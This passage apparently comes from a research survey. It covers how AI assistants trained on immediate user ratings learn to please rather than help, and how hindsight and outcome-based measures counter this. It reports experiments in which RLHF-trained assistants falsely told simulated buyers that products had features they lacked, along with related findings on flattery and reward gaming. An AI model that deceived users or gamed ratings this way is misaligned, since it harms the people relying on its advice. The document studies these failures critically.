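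But if the world model gives the set a 60 percent chance, the false promise scores +0.2, because it persuades the buyer to take a set whose chances the model overestimates. Independence therefore doesn't guarantee honesty when the simulated outcomes are too optimistic.

The argument also assumes that the rater sees enough of the future. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees N steps ahead, and each further step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, the unseen part can change the difference between two assistants by at most:

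γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, that limit is 18 without hindsight, 2.2 after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50. It shrinks because the formula gives distant consequences less weight, so a harm that takes years to appear may hardly count. The proof also assumes that raters are more likely to choose the better outcome when its advantage is larger, which requires them to recognize which outcome is better. The Claude users who still believed in a conspiracy would not meet that condition, however long their ratings were delayed.

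It is easy to keep the conversation out of the world model when the user is shopping for a television, because the television's resolution is fixed before the conversation starts. It is harder for a breakup message. The world model needs the text of the message to predict how the partner will react, so if the assistant drafted it, the simulation includes the assistant's words.

### Satisfaction rises while utility falls

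When Liang and colleagues trained the assistants on immediate feedback, simulated buyers' satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell. A later version of the assistant would therefore get higher ratings than an early version from the same training run, but provide less utility.

The table gives the final results for Llama-2-7B, with the five-point ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the usual method for training with a preference model. DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from a fixed set of comparisons without one.

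| Training method | Feedback | Average rating | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A rating of 0.97 is about 4.9 out of 5. Since no outcome scores below −1 and only unsuitable purchases score below 0, an average of −0.71 means at least 71 percent of the simulated buyers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, which was worse for them than buying nothing.

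With immediate feedback, PPO did significantly more damage than DPO. This may be because PPO keeps testing new answers against the preference model, which puts more optimization pressure on that model's errors, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

The researchers also tested whether hindsight needs a world model stronger than the assistant. They replaced Llama-3.1-70B with the assistant's own, much smaller model. With PPO, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This is encouraging for training frontier models this way, since no stronger model would be available to simulate their outcomes. But predicting whether a television has a listed feature is a very easy simulation task, so the result may not hold for harder ones.

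### Saying yes whatever the facts

The same group later looked at what the assistants trained on immediate feedback had learned to say. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. For each of the 1,200 test scenarios, they took the cheapest item and made three versions. In one it had the feature the buyer wanted, in one it lacked it, and in one the feature was unspecified. They then counted how often the assistant claimed that the item had it. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

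| The assistant's information | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed it after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After RLHF, the assistant said yes most of the time regardless of the facts, so a buyer could learn almost nothing from a yes. With the three versions equally common, about 73 percent of the assistant's positive claims before RLHF were about items that its information showed to have the feature. After RLHF, that share fell to 39 percent, not much above the one third that a buyer could have expected without asking.

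The assistant might have become confused about the products. To check, the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature, took the probability it put on each answer as its internal belief, and compared that with what it told buyers. They defined an index:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is near 1 when claims are unrelated to beliefs. It is near 0 when beliefs closely predict claims, even if the assistant consistently says the opposite of what it believes, so a low value doesn't prove honesty. After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285. The assistant's beliefs held up better than its claims, so training mainly changed what it reported. If that is right, a better reward could restore honest answers without teaching the model anything new about televisions. The study didn't test this, because it compared models before and after ordinary RLHF,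 but Liang and colleagues recommend hindsight simulation as a remedy on the project's website.

Statements that are literally true but misleading also became more harmful after RLHF. Other things equal, a reply containing one was associated with a utility 0.49 lower before RLHF and 0.89 lower afterwards. This finding is less reliable than the count of false claims because a language model decided which replies were misleading, and people judging the same kinds of replies often disagreed with each other.

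### Restaurants, courses and general tests

Liang and colleagues repeated the training with advice on restaurants and online courses, using Llama-3-8B. Immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility substantially.

These repetitions are useful, but their tasks have the same structure as the shopping task. Each restaurant has a price and eight features, such as whether the pasta is fresh, and the customer requires one of them. Even ambiance is treated as something that is either right or wrong. Someone who asks where to take their parents for dinner has a vaguer goal, and may only find out during the meal what they wanted.

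The researchers also gave assistants trained only on shopping several general tests. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the version trained with hindsight did better than the version trained on immediate feedback. On two other collections of tests, Llama-3-8B scored as follows:

| Test | Before training | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval: spotting made-up answers | 57% | 50% | 58% |
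| HaluEval: spotting made-up summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |
| TrustLLM: average accuracy on tests of made-up content | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| TrustLLM: refusing to reveal private data | 62% | 58% | 71% |

The HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. The original model did only slightly better than that, and training on immediate feedback removed most of its small advantage. Still, it is surprising that training on shopping advice affected these scores at all. *Machine Bullshit* found a similar spillover in the harmful direction. Across 100 other assistant roles, such as financial adviser or dating coach, four kinds of empty or misleading language became about 8 to 10 percent more frequent after the shopping training, compared with 27 to 58 percent in the shop.

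### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people in the United States. Ten people used each version in each of ten scenarios, and nobody took part twice. Participants saw three items with hidden features and received a requirement. They could ask about the feature, ask about the price, or go ahead and decide. After a second chance to ask, they bought an item or left.

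Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, while non-buyers received no new information. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The study therefore measured approval and outcome in the same people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
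| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row is best read as a tie, because with 100 people per assistant, the difference of 0.05 has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 either way. These people couldn't tell the two assistants apart, whereas a strict reversal would require them to prefer the worse one. A developer with only the first ratings would have had no reason to choose the assistant that served buyers far better.

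Among people who used the assistant trained on hindsight, higher immediate ratings also correlated with higher utility (p = 0.0005). There was no significant correlation for the assistant trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47). This makes sense if a dishonest assistant gives everyone the same good news, while an honest one disappoints people immediately when nothing suits them.

Liang and colleagues call the first correlation strong, but with 100 people that p-value corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.34. The second would be about 0.07, either positive or negative. If both are positive, the difference between them is only borderline significant. The safer conclusion is that the usefulness of a satisfaction rating can depend on how the developer trained the assistant. A company that finds a good correlation before training on ratings shouldn't assume it will hold afterward.

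Participants chose questions from a short menu and read replies that the models had written in advance, so everyone who asked the same question in the same scenario saw the same text. The p-values for the main differences are tiny (around 0.00000004 for utility), so the result is very unlikely to depend on which people took part. It is less certain to hold in other scenarios, because the study used only ten. However, the researchers drew those ten at random from the test set, and the assistant trained with hindsight did consistently better across them.

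The purchase was also hypothetical. Participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes and had no use for the television. They may have cared less about the choice than real buyers, or believed the assistant more readily because they couldn't check elsewhere. Since every participant had an assistant, the study shows which assistant was better, but not how much either helped compared with reading the product page.

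### Returns as a measure of regret

A return is more informative than a rating in one respect, because the buyer has to act on their disappointment. In this study, though, returning a product took one click and cost nothing. Real buyers have to repack a television, so they may keep one they regret. They may also return one that matched its description if it looks too big in the living room.

Returns also don't measure regret that a buyer would feel only if they knew more. Liang and colleagues publish a case where hindsight training failed this way. A customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A has them and costs $950, option B has them and costs $770, and option C costs $584 but doesn't specify its racks. The Llama-2-7B assistant trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only A met the requirement. The customer bought A, which scores 770/950, or 0.81. Because the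 dishwasher does what they wanted and they never hear about B, they have no reason to return it or lower their rating.

Simulated outcomes have an advantage over real ones here because oracle hindsight lets a simulated buyer learn about the dishwasher they didn't buy, which hardly any real buyer will do.

The return rate also has the weakness that people who buy nothing can't return anything, so an assistant could lower it by talking customers out of good purchases. The utility score partly corrects for this, because leaving the shop scores 0 and a suitable purchase scores more. The assistant trained with hindsight had higher average utility, which shows that it wasn't merely discouraging people from buying.

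Online shops already record returns, so they can study them at a scale that satisfaction surveys rarely reach. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Donati and Sarvary, 2025) reports randomized experiments with millions of users of an online retailer, which added generative AI to customer service, product matching and other parts of the business. Sales rose, mainly because more visitors bought something, and neither return rates nor customer ratings got worse. So AI can increase sales without an obvious increase in regret. This result doesn't contradict the shopping experiment, which deliberately trained an assistant to please buyers before delivery. It also doesn't show whether the extra purchases were good ones, since an unchanged return rate on more sales means more returns in total.

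### Asking the same person twice

When people rate the same conversation twice, researchers can see how each person's opinion changes instead of comparing different groups. In the shopping study, the average rating of the assistant trained on immediate feedback dropped by 1.09 points once people knew the outcome, while the average for the assistant trained on feedback given after the outcome hardly changed (p = 0.90). A weakness of the method is that people asked to rate the service again just after reading that their purchase failed can guess what the researchers expect.

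Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried the same thing in ordinary life. Eight people installed a browser extension that prompted them to rate their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on subjects such as shopping, travel and homework. When a later email resembled one of those conversations, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about a trip, the extension prompted them to rate the conversation again. Over two weeks, it collected 71 pairs of ratings, made 44 hours apart on average.

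Trust fell in 32 of the pairs and rose in 8, with an average change of −0.38 on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). Ratings of accuracy and clarity also fell more often than they rose, but the changes weren't statistically significant. If none of the five qualities tested had changed and the tests were independent, there would be a 23 percent chance of at least one passing the usual significance threshold by luck. The pairs came from only eight people, and 69 percent of the recorded conversations were about homework.

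The interviews show more about how people change their minds. One participant confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject. In both cases the new rating followed a check against another source. The passage of two days might not have changed the ratings by itself, and an email on a similar subject doesn't mean that the person has learned how the advice turned out.

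### A language model as the customer

In the shopping experiment, all the ratings used for training came from Llama-3.1-70B playing the buyer, not from people, so the training results depend on how well the model imitates a human buyer. Liang and colleagues checked this on ten scenarios, with 30 people comparing the two stores in each. The model's preferred store matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time.

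Ten matches out of ten is a good result but statistically compatible with a true match rate of about 70 percent. Majority votes also hide disagreement. If 60 percent of people prefer one store, a model that always picks it will usually match the majority, but it will be wrong for about four people in ten.

Predicting individuals can be much harder. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model saw some of a buyer's choices between product descriptions and predicted the rest. It was right 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the study concludes that this is too low to replace human evaluation. Those choices depend partly on taste, whereas nearly anyone would be annoyed to receive a television without the one feature they had asked for. A simulated customer may therefore be adequate for the shop but not for advice on which flat to rent, where taste matters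 more.

The wording of the satisfaction question probably exaggerates the effect of hindsight as well. The simulated buyer's instructions describe a 1 as service with misleading or incorrect information and a 5 as service with clear and accurate information, so a buyer who knows that the assistant lied can hardly give a 5. This affects the satisfaction ratings but not the comparisons used for training, in which the buyer only chose the store with the more satisfactory service.

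The assistants were also small models from 2023 and 2024, and the experiment trained them on a single kind of feedback. Commercial developers combine several rewards, some of which penalize false statements directly, so a current assistant trained partly on immediate ratings would probably not claim a missing feature two thirds of the time, though it might learn less obvious ways to please the buyer. The experiment shows that immediate ratings can teach a model to deceive when nothing else restrains it, and that feedback on a simple, checkable outcome can prevent much of that deception.

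### Other ways to train on consequences

Other researchers have taken up the idea of training on consequences, though none of the work below repeats the shopping experiment with newer models or real purchases. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) has a model project the events that might follow from its answer, simulate feedback from the groups affected, and use that feedback to revise the answer. It then trains the model to give such revised answers from the start. Because the projection begins with the answer, it may lack the independence that hindsight simulation relies on. An answer that plays down a risk could lead the simulator to project a future in which that risk never occurs.

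*Future-as-Label* (2026) avoids simulation by training a model to predict real events that have already happened, while hiding any information that came out afterwards. The model's predictions can then be graded immediately against what actually happened. This works well for forecasts, because most events would have happened whatever the model predicted. It is harder for advice, because a shop's records contain the outcome for the television a customer bought but not for the one a different assistant would have recommended.

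*MONA* (2025) instead relies on foresight feedback deliberately. It rewards an AI agent for the immediate result of each step plus an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects, because an agent rewarded for eventual outcomes can learn multi-step strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. For example, a shopping assistant that stays in touch with buyers after delivery could earn good hindsight ratings by convincing them that they never needed 8K. Liang and colleagues' assistants couldn't do this because they spoke to buyers only before the purchase.

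The two approaches are easier to reconcile if the overseer isn't the customer. Unlike a buyer, an overseer with access to the product data can reject the false promise before anyone orders the television.

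## Choosing a measure of realized benefit

Before training or testing an assistant on consequences, a developer has to decide which consequences to measure. In the shopping experiment this was easy, because Liang and colleagues had assigned each buyer a requirement. People seeking advice about chest pain or a bad boss have no assigned requirement, and studies of such advice have used very different outcomes. In the table, the delay is the time between the help and the outcome measure.

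| Study | Approval measure | Outcome measure | Delay | Compared with | Did the two agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Usefulness, enjoyment | Errors on questions with a right answer | None | Ordinary chatbot | Yes, roughly |
| Tan and colleagues | Satisfaction | Clinicians' ratings | None | Plain chatbot | Yes between chatbots, no clear link between conversations |
| Shekar and colleagues | Trust, satisfaction | Physicians' grading | None | Inaccurate answers | Weakly |
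| Sharma and colleagues | Thumbs up or down | Signs of harm in the transcript | Usually none | Average rated conversation | No for false beliefs, yes for regretted actions |
| Liang and colleagues | Satisfaction | Utility of the purchase | Minutes | Assistant trained on hindsight | No, ratings tied |
| Bo and colleagues | Helpfulness, enjoyment | Performance of the repaired program | None | Less sycophantic chatbot | No, ratings tied |
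| Li and colleagues | Sense of own success | Discs when playing alone | Next two games | No assistant | No, results tied |
| Kirk and colleagues | Engagement | Mental and social health | One month | Colder versions | No, health tied |
| Becker and colleagues | Estimated time saved | Working time | None | Same programmers without AI | No, opposite |
| Bastani and colleagues | Sense of having learned | Test without AI | After practice | Practice without AI | No, too optimistic |
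| Cheng and colleagues | Quality, trust | Willingness to make amends | None | Disapproving chatbot | No, if making amends is a benefit |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Helpfulness | Satisfaction with other people | Up to three weeks | Neutral chatbot | No, opposite |
| Carrell and West | Student evaluations | Results in later courses | Later terms | Other professors | No, opposite tendency |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Value of the advice, intention to follow it | Well-being | Two to three weeks | Talk about hobbies | Both taken, link not reported |
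| Liu and colleagues | None | Problems solved alone | None | Practice without AI | Never taken together |
| Bean and colleagues | None | Condition named, action chosen | None | Any other source | Never taken together |
| Schneiders and colleagues | Willingness to act on the advice | None | Not applicable | Lawyers' advice | Never taken together |
| OpenAI's April update | Thumbs, side-by-side choices | None | Not applicable | Earlier version | Never taken together |

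No study that followed up after two weeks or more reported that the option people liked better also left them better off. But the table is a poor guide to how often approval fails to match benefit, because researchers look for gaps where they expect them. For example, several of these teams studied flattery, but few studied requests for recipes.

### What a good measure needs

The outcome should matter to the person. A television's resolution matters to someone who wants 8K, but it didn't matter much to participants who were never going to own it.

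The assistant also shouldn't be able to change the measure by persuasion alone. We can check this by imagining an assistant that changes only what the user believes. The television's resolution passes this test because it would stay the same, but a five-star rating given before delivery fails because it would go up. Feelings are harder to classify because reassuring someone can be a real benefit. For feelings, it helps to ask whether the person would still feel better if they knew everything the assistant knew.

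Researchers have to measure late enough for the effect to appear. Kirk and colleagues found no effect on emotional or social health after a single conversation. After a month, people who had discussed emotional issues had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics (−0.06 standard deviations, interval −0.11 to −0.01). The difference is tiny, and people were not randomly assigned to one conversation or a month of them, but a study that stopped on the first day could not have found it. With a longer wait, however, more participants drop out, unrelated events add noise, and the developer may replace the model before the result arrives.

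Finally, measuring realized benefit requires a proper comparison group. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a well-being app called Flourish among students. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, probably because students were making friends, but it fell faster among those with the app. Without the control group, the whole decline would have looked like an effect of the app.

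### Kinds of outcome

An assistant can't easily use charm to inflate a task result, such as whether a program runs or how long a job took. But a task result leaves out what the person learned, and an assistant can improve it by doing more of the work, as the assistant in the fraction experiments did. The result also depends on which tasks people choose. If the score comes from a fixed set of checks, a program can pass them and still fail in use.

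When an outcome would take too long to observe or depend too much on chance, researchers can judge the user's decision against a reference standard, such as what a physician would do. This method doesn't penalize a good decision that turns out badly by luck, but it doesn't measure whether the person carries the decision out. The standard may also be debatable. Cheng and colleagues compared the models' advice with human advice from top-voted forum replies and professional columnists, which they note probably reflects prevailing American norms. They present the human advice as a description of what people say, not as a standard for what models should say. If a developer trains an assistant on graders' verdicts, the assistant can learn what graders like, such as a cautious tone, without giving better advice.

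Unlike the previous two measures, unaided performance measures what the person can do. Beyond the usual steps of a withdrawal design, Trattner recommends waiting before the test and stating whether participants may use ordinary web search, because tests with and without search measure different abilities. The study should also include two comparison groups, one that practices without AI and one that doesn't practice, because an assistant may teach people more than doing nothing would but less than practice would. This measure doesn't capture the assistant's value while it is available. An assistant could also score well by refusing to help, since users would then have to practice.

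Returning a purchase or canceling a subscription takes some effort, so people who do either are usually dissatisfied. But many choices can't be reversed, such as sending a message to an ex. A company can also lower its return rate by making returns difficult, or by having the same assistant handle them and talk customers out of them. Reported regret covers choices that can't be reversed, but people have to be asked whether they regret following the advice. Akbulut and colleagues measured whether people regretted what they had disclosed to the chatbot, which someone could regret while still being glad of the advice.

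Well-being scales come closest to measuring what most people ultimately care about, but they are not very sensitive to narrow improvements. If advice raises the scores on five of 90 questions by one point each and doesn't affect the rest, a simple average rises by less than 0.06 points. Scores can also change because people's standards change. An assistant could game a well-being scale by cheering people up just before they fill it in.

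### Ratings given later

A later rating is inexpensive to collect and lets the user decide what mattered. It works when the outcome corrects any false impression the assistant gave, as when a user receives a television bought on the assistant's advice. Without that correction, a persuasive assistant raises the later rating as easily as the early one, and neither rating reflects harms that users never notice.

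People can misjudge how useful help was even after seeing their results. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people work out the best age to start claiming a US Social Security pension in a series of made-up cases. During practice, a third got useful explanations of the right answer, a third got explanations that added no new information, and a third got none. Everyone then took a test without explanations, and after each case they saw how many years off they were and how much bonus money they had earned.

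Only after this test did they rate their satisfaction. People with useful explanations had made smaller errors than people with empty ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with what they had been given. They knew how well they had done but not how well they would have done with the other explanations, and waiting longer wouldn't have told them. (The evidence that useful explanations beat having none is more mixed. They led to significantly higher bonuses, but the difference in errors fell just short of significance.)

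### Asking raters to imagine the future

Asking raters which advice would be better in the long run avoids the wait for outcomes, but it measures only predicted benefit. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method with posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Teachers, fitness coaches, counselors and others with experience of giving advice compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with popular human replies, without knowing which was which. They ranked the replies once for overall effectiveness and once for likely long-term benefit. The models' replies ranked higher on both, with a larger lead on long-term benefit.

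Nobody followed the advice, so this isn't evidence that the models' advice does people more good over time. As in foresight feedback, the raters predicted an outcome, though one further in the future, and their predictions could depend on how convincing the reply was. A neat plan for getting up at six looks more promising than "it took me three years and I still slip", regardless of which would actually help someone get up.

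The wording of the question changes raters' answers. In a second study by Kumar and colleagues, raters placed human replies polished by a language model first for overall quality, but placed GPT-4o's own replies, polished the same way, first for long-term benefit. Asking about the long term may therefore lead raters to consider things they would otherwise ignore. To find out whether it makes their predictions more accurate, researchers would have to follow people who tried the advice.

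A simulated outcome isn't a measured one either, though the assistant at least can't sway a simulator that never sees the conversation.

### Code that programmers keep

GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, uses a delayed measure that takes almost no effort to collect. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimized Copilot's suggestions for how often programmers accepted them. It then realized that this could favor lots of short, simple suggestions, so it began to optimize for accepted and retained characters as well. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by teams at Microsoft, defines this measure as the number of characters a user accepts and hasn't reverted 30 seconds or 5 minutes later. Each user's total is capped at 35,000 so that a few heavy users don't dominate the average. The teams randomly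 assign users to different versions of Copilot, so they can compare the versions fairly.

Five minutes is long enough to notice that a suggestion is nonsense but often too short to find a subtle bug. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), 2,047 programmers accepted an average of 504 suggestions each over about four weeks, of which 329 were unchanged after 30 seconds and 241 after ten minutes. Counting suggestions with small edits as kept raises the 30-second figure to 434, so the definition of "kept" matters about as much as the delay.

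The same study found that acceptance rate predicted programmers' perceived productivity better than any measure of whether code was kept, although the correlation was only 0.24. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that acceptance rate is good enough for coarse monitoring, but they were predicting perceived productivity. The programmers in METR's study felt faster when they were slower, so a measure that tracks perceived productivity more closely may be a worse guide to realized benefit.

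Retained characters are also easy to inflate, because longer code isn't necessarily more useful. GitHub reports that an early round of reinforcement learning produced overly long suggestions with too many comments. It doesn't attribute this to the use of retained characters, but busy programmers tend to leave harmless comments in, which raises the count.

Acceptance rates have a different weakness, which is that they can rise even when users accept fewer suggestions. When GitHub updated a related feature that suggests the next edit, the acceptance rate rose by 26.5 percent while the rate at which it showed suggestions fell by 24.5 percent. Multiplying 1.265 by 0.755 gives 0.955, so programmers accepted slightly fewer suggestions per opportunity than before. That may well be an improvement, because unwanted suggestions interrupt people, but the acceptance rate alone can't show whether it is.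 The Microsoft teams therefore look at several measures together and have staff try out the model.

Following code for longer creates other problems. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) estimates that at any given time, a line written by an AI agent is about 10 percent less likely to be modified than a line written by a person. According to the paper's subtitle, such verdicts depend on measurement choices. These include how the researchers track a line when the code around it changes. Code may also survive because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

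### Comparing results in different units

The shopping study measured ratings from 1 to 5 and utility from −1 to 1, so comparing the two gaps requires Cohen's d. With two groups of equal size, the formula is:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ √((s₁² + s₂²) ÷ 2)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups. For utility, Liang and colleagues report averages of 0.43 and −0.16, with standard deviations of 0.60 and 0.87. The difference is 0.59 and the combined spread is 0.75, so d is 0.79.

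| Measure | Difference | Typical spread | d | Which assistant did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | Trained on immediate feedback |
| Utility | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 | Trained on hindsight |
| Rating after the outcome | 1.06 | 1.34 | 0.79 | Trained on hindsight |
| Regret rate | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.91 | Trained on hindsight |

Each d has a margin of error of nearly 0.3, so the early ratings show no clear difference, while the difference in utility is at least moderate. If scores followed a bell curve, a random user of the assistant trained on hindsight would get more utility than a random user of the other assistant about 71 percent of the time. The assistant trained on immediate feedback would get the higher early rating about 51 percent of the time.

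The later rating separated the two assistants as clearly as utility did. This is expected in a shop where buyers had a single requirement and learned whether the item met it, but we have no reason to expect the same match for career advice.

Cohen's d has limits as a common scale for comparing effects. It depends on how much people vary, so dividing the utility gap by the spread in only one of the groups would give 0.68 or 0.98, depending on the group. It also doesn't reflect how much an outcome matters. The flattering chatbot's effect on satisfaction with other people was a d of 0.20, about a quarter of the shopping effect, but most people value enjoying their friends more than having a good television.

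### Who decides what counts as a benefit

Measuring realized benefit requires someone to decide what counts as a benefit. The user is the obvious choice, since they have to live with the result. But users want different things, even from a code editor. GitHub found that some programmers wanted fewer suggestions while others wanted them constantly, and concluded that there is no universal preference.

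The goals users express depend on when and how researchers ask. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what kinds of support they wanted when discussing a personal problem. Emotional support mattered much less to them from an AI than from someone close to them (d = 0.77), while practical information mattered equally from both. Yet in the same team's choice study, most of a second group preferred the flattering chatbot, largely because it made them feel understood. Either the first group didn't know what it would enjoy, or the second was drawn to something it hadn't come for. A developer who promises to serve users' own goals still has to decide whether to rely on the support people say they want or the chatbot they choose.

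Experts can set the standard for realized benefit. In medicine and law, this makes sense for questions of fact, such as whether a symptom is an emergency. It works much less well for choosing between a safe job and a risky one, because a career coach knows more about jobs than the client does but not more about how much risk the client should want.

Later endorsement is an attractive compromise because it leaves the judgment to the user but waits until they know more. However, the assistant may have changed the user by then. Someone whom a chatbot persuaded to drop their friends may sincerely approve a year later. It's also unclear when to ask, since a teenager who hates being made to do fractions may be grateful at 30.

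Any standard other than what the user wants right now can be criticized as paternalistic, because it may override people's choices for their own good. Liu and colleagues are open to this criticism when they argue that AI should know when not to help, as good human collaborators do. An adult who asks for an answer and gets a hint might reasonably object that they didn't ask to be taught. The company that chose to have the AI give hints doesn't know why they wanted the answer, and it isn't accountable to them the way a school is to parents.

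One reply to the charge of paternalism is that measuring a benefit doesn't force it on anyone. A developer could find that an assistant makes people worse at fractions, tell them, and let them decide whether to use it. In many of the clearest cases, there is also no conflict of values. The buyer wanted 8K, and the programmers thought they were saving time. Judging an assistant by a goal the user already has corrects a factual mistake, and it's odd to call that paternalism.

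Approval isn't a neutral default either. A developer has to train the assistant toward something, and choosing immediate ratings favors what the user wants now over what they will want next month, without the user having made that choice.

The preference for flattery is also weaker evidence of an informed choice than it looks. Participants chose after short conversations, without knowing how three weeks of flattery had affected other people. A better test would be to tell participants about this effect before they choose.

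Some users would surely still choose the flattering chatbot, and these replies don't apply to them. If an adult knows that a chatbot may make evenings with friends slightly less satisfying and wants it anyway, an effect of 0.20 on one self-reported measure is a weak reason to refuse. A clear warning and a setting they can change seem enough. The case for overriding the user is much stronger when they want to hear that their chest pain is nothing, because the harm may be fatal and they are asking about a fact.

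## Why good average agreement can still mislead training

Users' ratings are much easier to collect than a developer's chosen measure of benefit, but they can mislead training even when the two mostly agree. The agreement may reflect differences between users or tasks, whereas preference training compares answers to the same request. Training also favors the highest-rated answers, where ratings and benefit may agree much less than they do on average.

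### Agreement between requests and within a request

Because a preference model learns only from differences between answers, ratings that are uniformly too high do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point about best-of-n sampling. If the rating always equals the benefit plus a constant, the answer with the highest rating also has the highest benefit. The constant can vary between requests, so people may rate recipes generously and legal advice harshly without misleading the training, as long as they treat all answers to the same request alike.

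In this made-up example, two people each see two answers to their request:

| Request | Answer | Benefit | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Careful | 9 | 4.7 |
| Recipe | Flattering | 8 | 4.8 |
| Legal dispute | Careful | 2 | 2.9 |
| Legal dispute | Flattering | 1 | 3.0 |

Ratings and benefit correlate at 0.98 across the four answers because both are high for recipes and low for legal disputes. But for both requests, the flattering answer has the higher rating and the lower benefit, so training on these comparisons would make the assistant worse.

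A low correlation between ratings and benefit can also mislead. If some people give nearly everything five stars and others rarely go above three, ratings from different people will correlate poorly with benefit, even if each person would correctly rank two answers to their own question. Tan and colleagues found no clear link between patients' and clinicians' ratings across medical conversations, but this doesn't show that patients would have picked the worse of two answers.

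Users usually give a thumbs up or down to a single answer, with no second answer for comparison. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on a chatbot in public use, reports that the ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down varied significantly between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model trained to predict thumbs could therefore do well using only the kind of conversation, regardless of the quality of the answer.

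### Two bad answers in a hundred

Even good agreement within a request may not be enough. Suppose an assistant answers the same request many times, and its answers fall into three types:

| Type of answer | Share | Benefit | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 1 | 4 |
| Poor | 49% | 0 | 2 |
| False but pleasing | 2% | −1 | 5 |

The average benefit is 0.49 − 0.02 = 0.47, and the average rating is 3.04. The average product of benefit and rating is 0.49 × 4 − 0.02 × 5 = 1.86. The covariance, which measures how much benefit and rating vary together, is therefore 1.86 − 0.47 × 3.04 = 0.431. Dividing by the product of the standard deviations, 0.538 and 1.029, gives a correlation of 0.78.

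That would be a very good result for a satisfaction survey. Ratings also look good in direct comparisons. If we draw two answers of different types at random, the higher-rated one is better 92 percent of the time.

Now suppose the developer draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest rating. The chosen answer is false if at least one of the n is false, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It is poor only if all n are poor, which has a probability of 0.49ⁿ. Otherwise it is good. So:

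expected benefit = (0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ) − (1 − 0.98ⁿ) = 2 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ − 1

| n | Chance that the chosen answer is false | Average rating | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3.04 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 8% | 3.96 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 28% | 4.28 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 87% | 4.87 | −0.73 |

At first, selection mostly replaces poor answers with good ones. With four answers to choose from (n = 4), there is only a 6 percent chance that all are poor, so adding more can do little to reduce that risk. But each added answer raises the chance that at least one is false. Benefit peaks at n = 4, is below its starting level by n = 16, and is negative from n = 35, while the average rating rises throughout.

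Making the false answers rarer delays this but doesn't prevent it. If their share is f and the rest are half good and half poor, benefit turns negative when n reaches about 0.69/f, or around 700 if one answer in a thousand is false. So however small the average rating error is on the original answers, enough optimization pressure can still select the worst ones, as long as the errors fall on the answers with the highest ratings.

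### When selection always helps

The same correlation of 0.78 would be harmless if ratings and benefit were jointly normal. Each would then follow a bell curve, and average benefit would rise in a straight line with the rating. Measured in standard deviations, the gain from best-of-n sampling would be:

gain in benefit = correlation × gain in rating

The best of 4 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77 above it, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it. This gives very different results from the three types of answer:

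| n | Gain in benefit, jointly normal | Gain in benefit, three types of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.80 | +0.59 |
| 16 | +1.38 | −0.04 |
| 100 | +1.96 | −2.24 |

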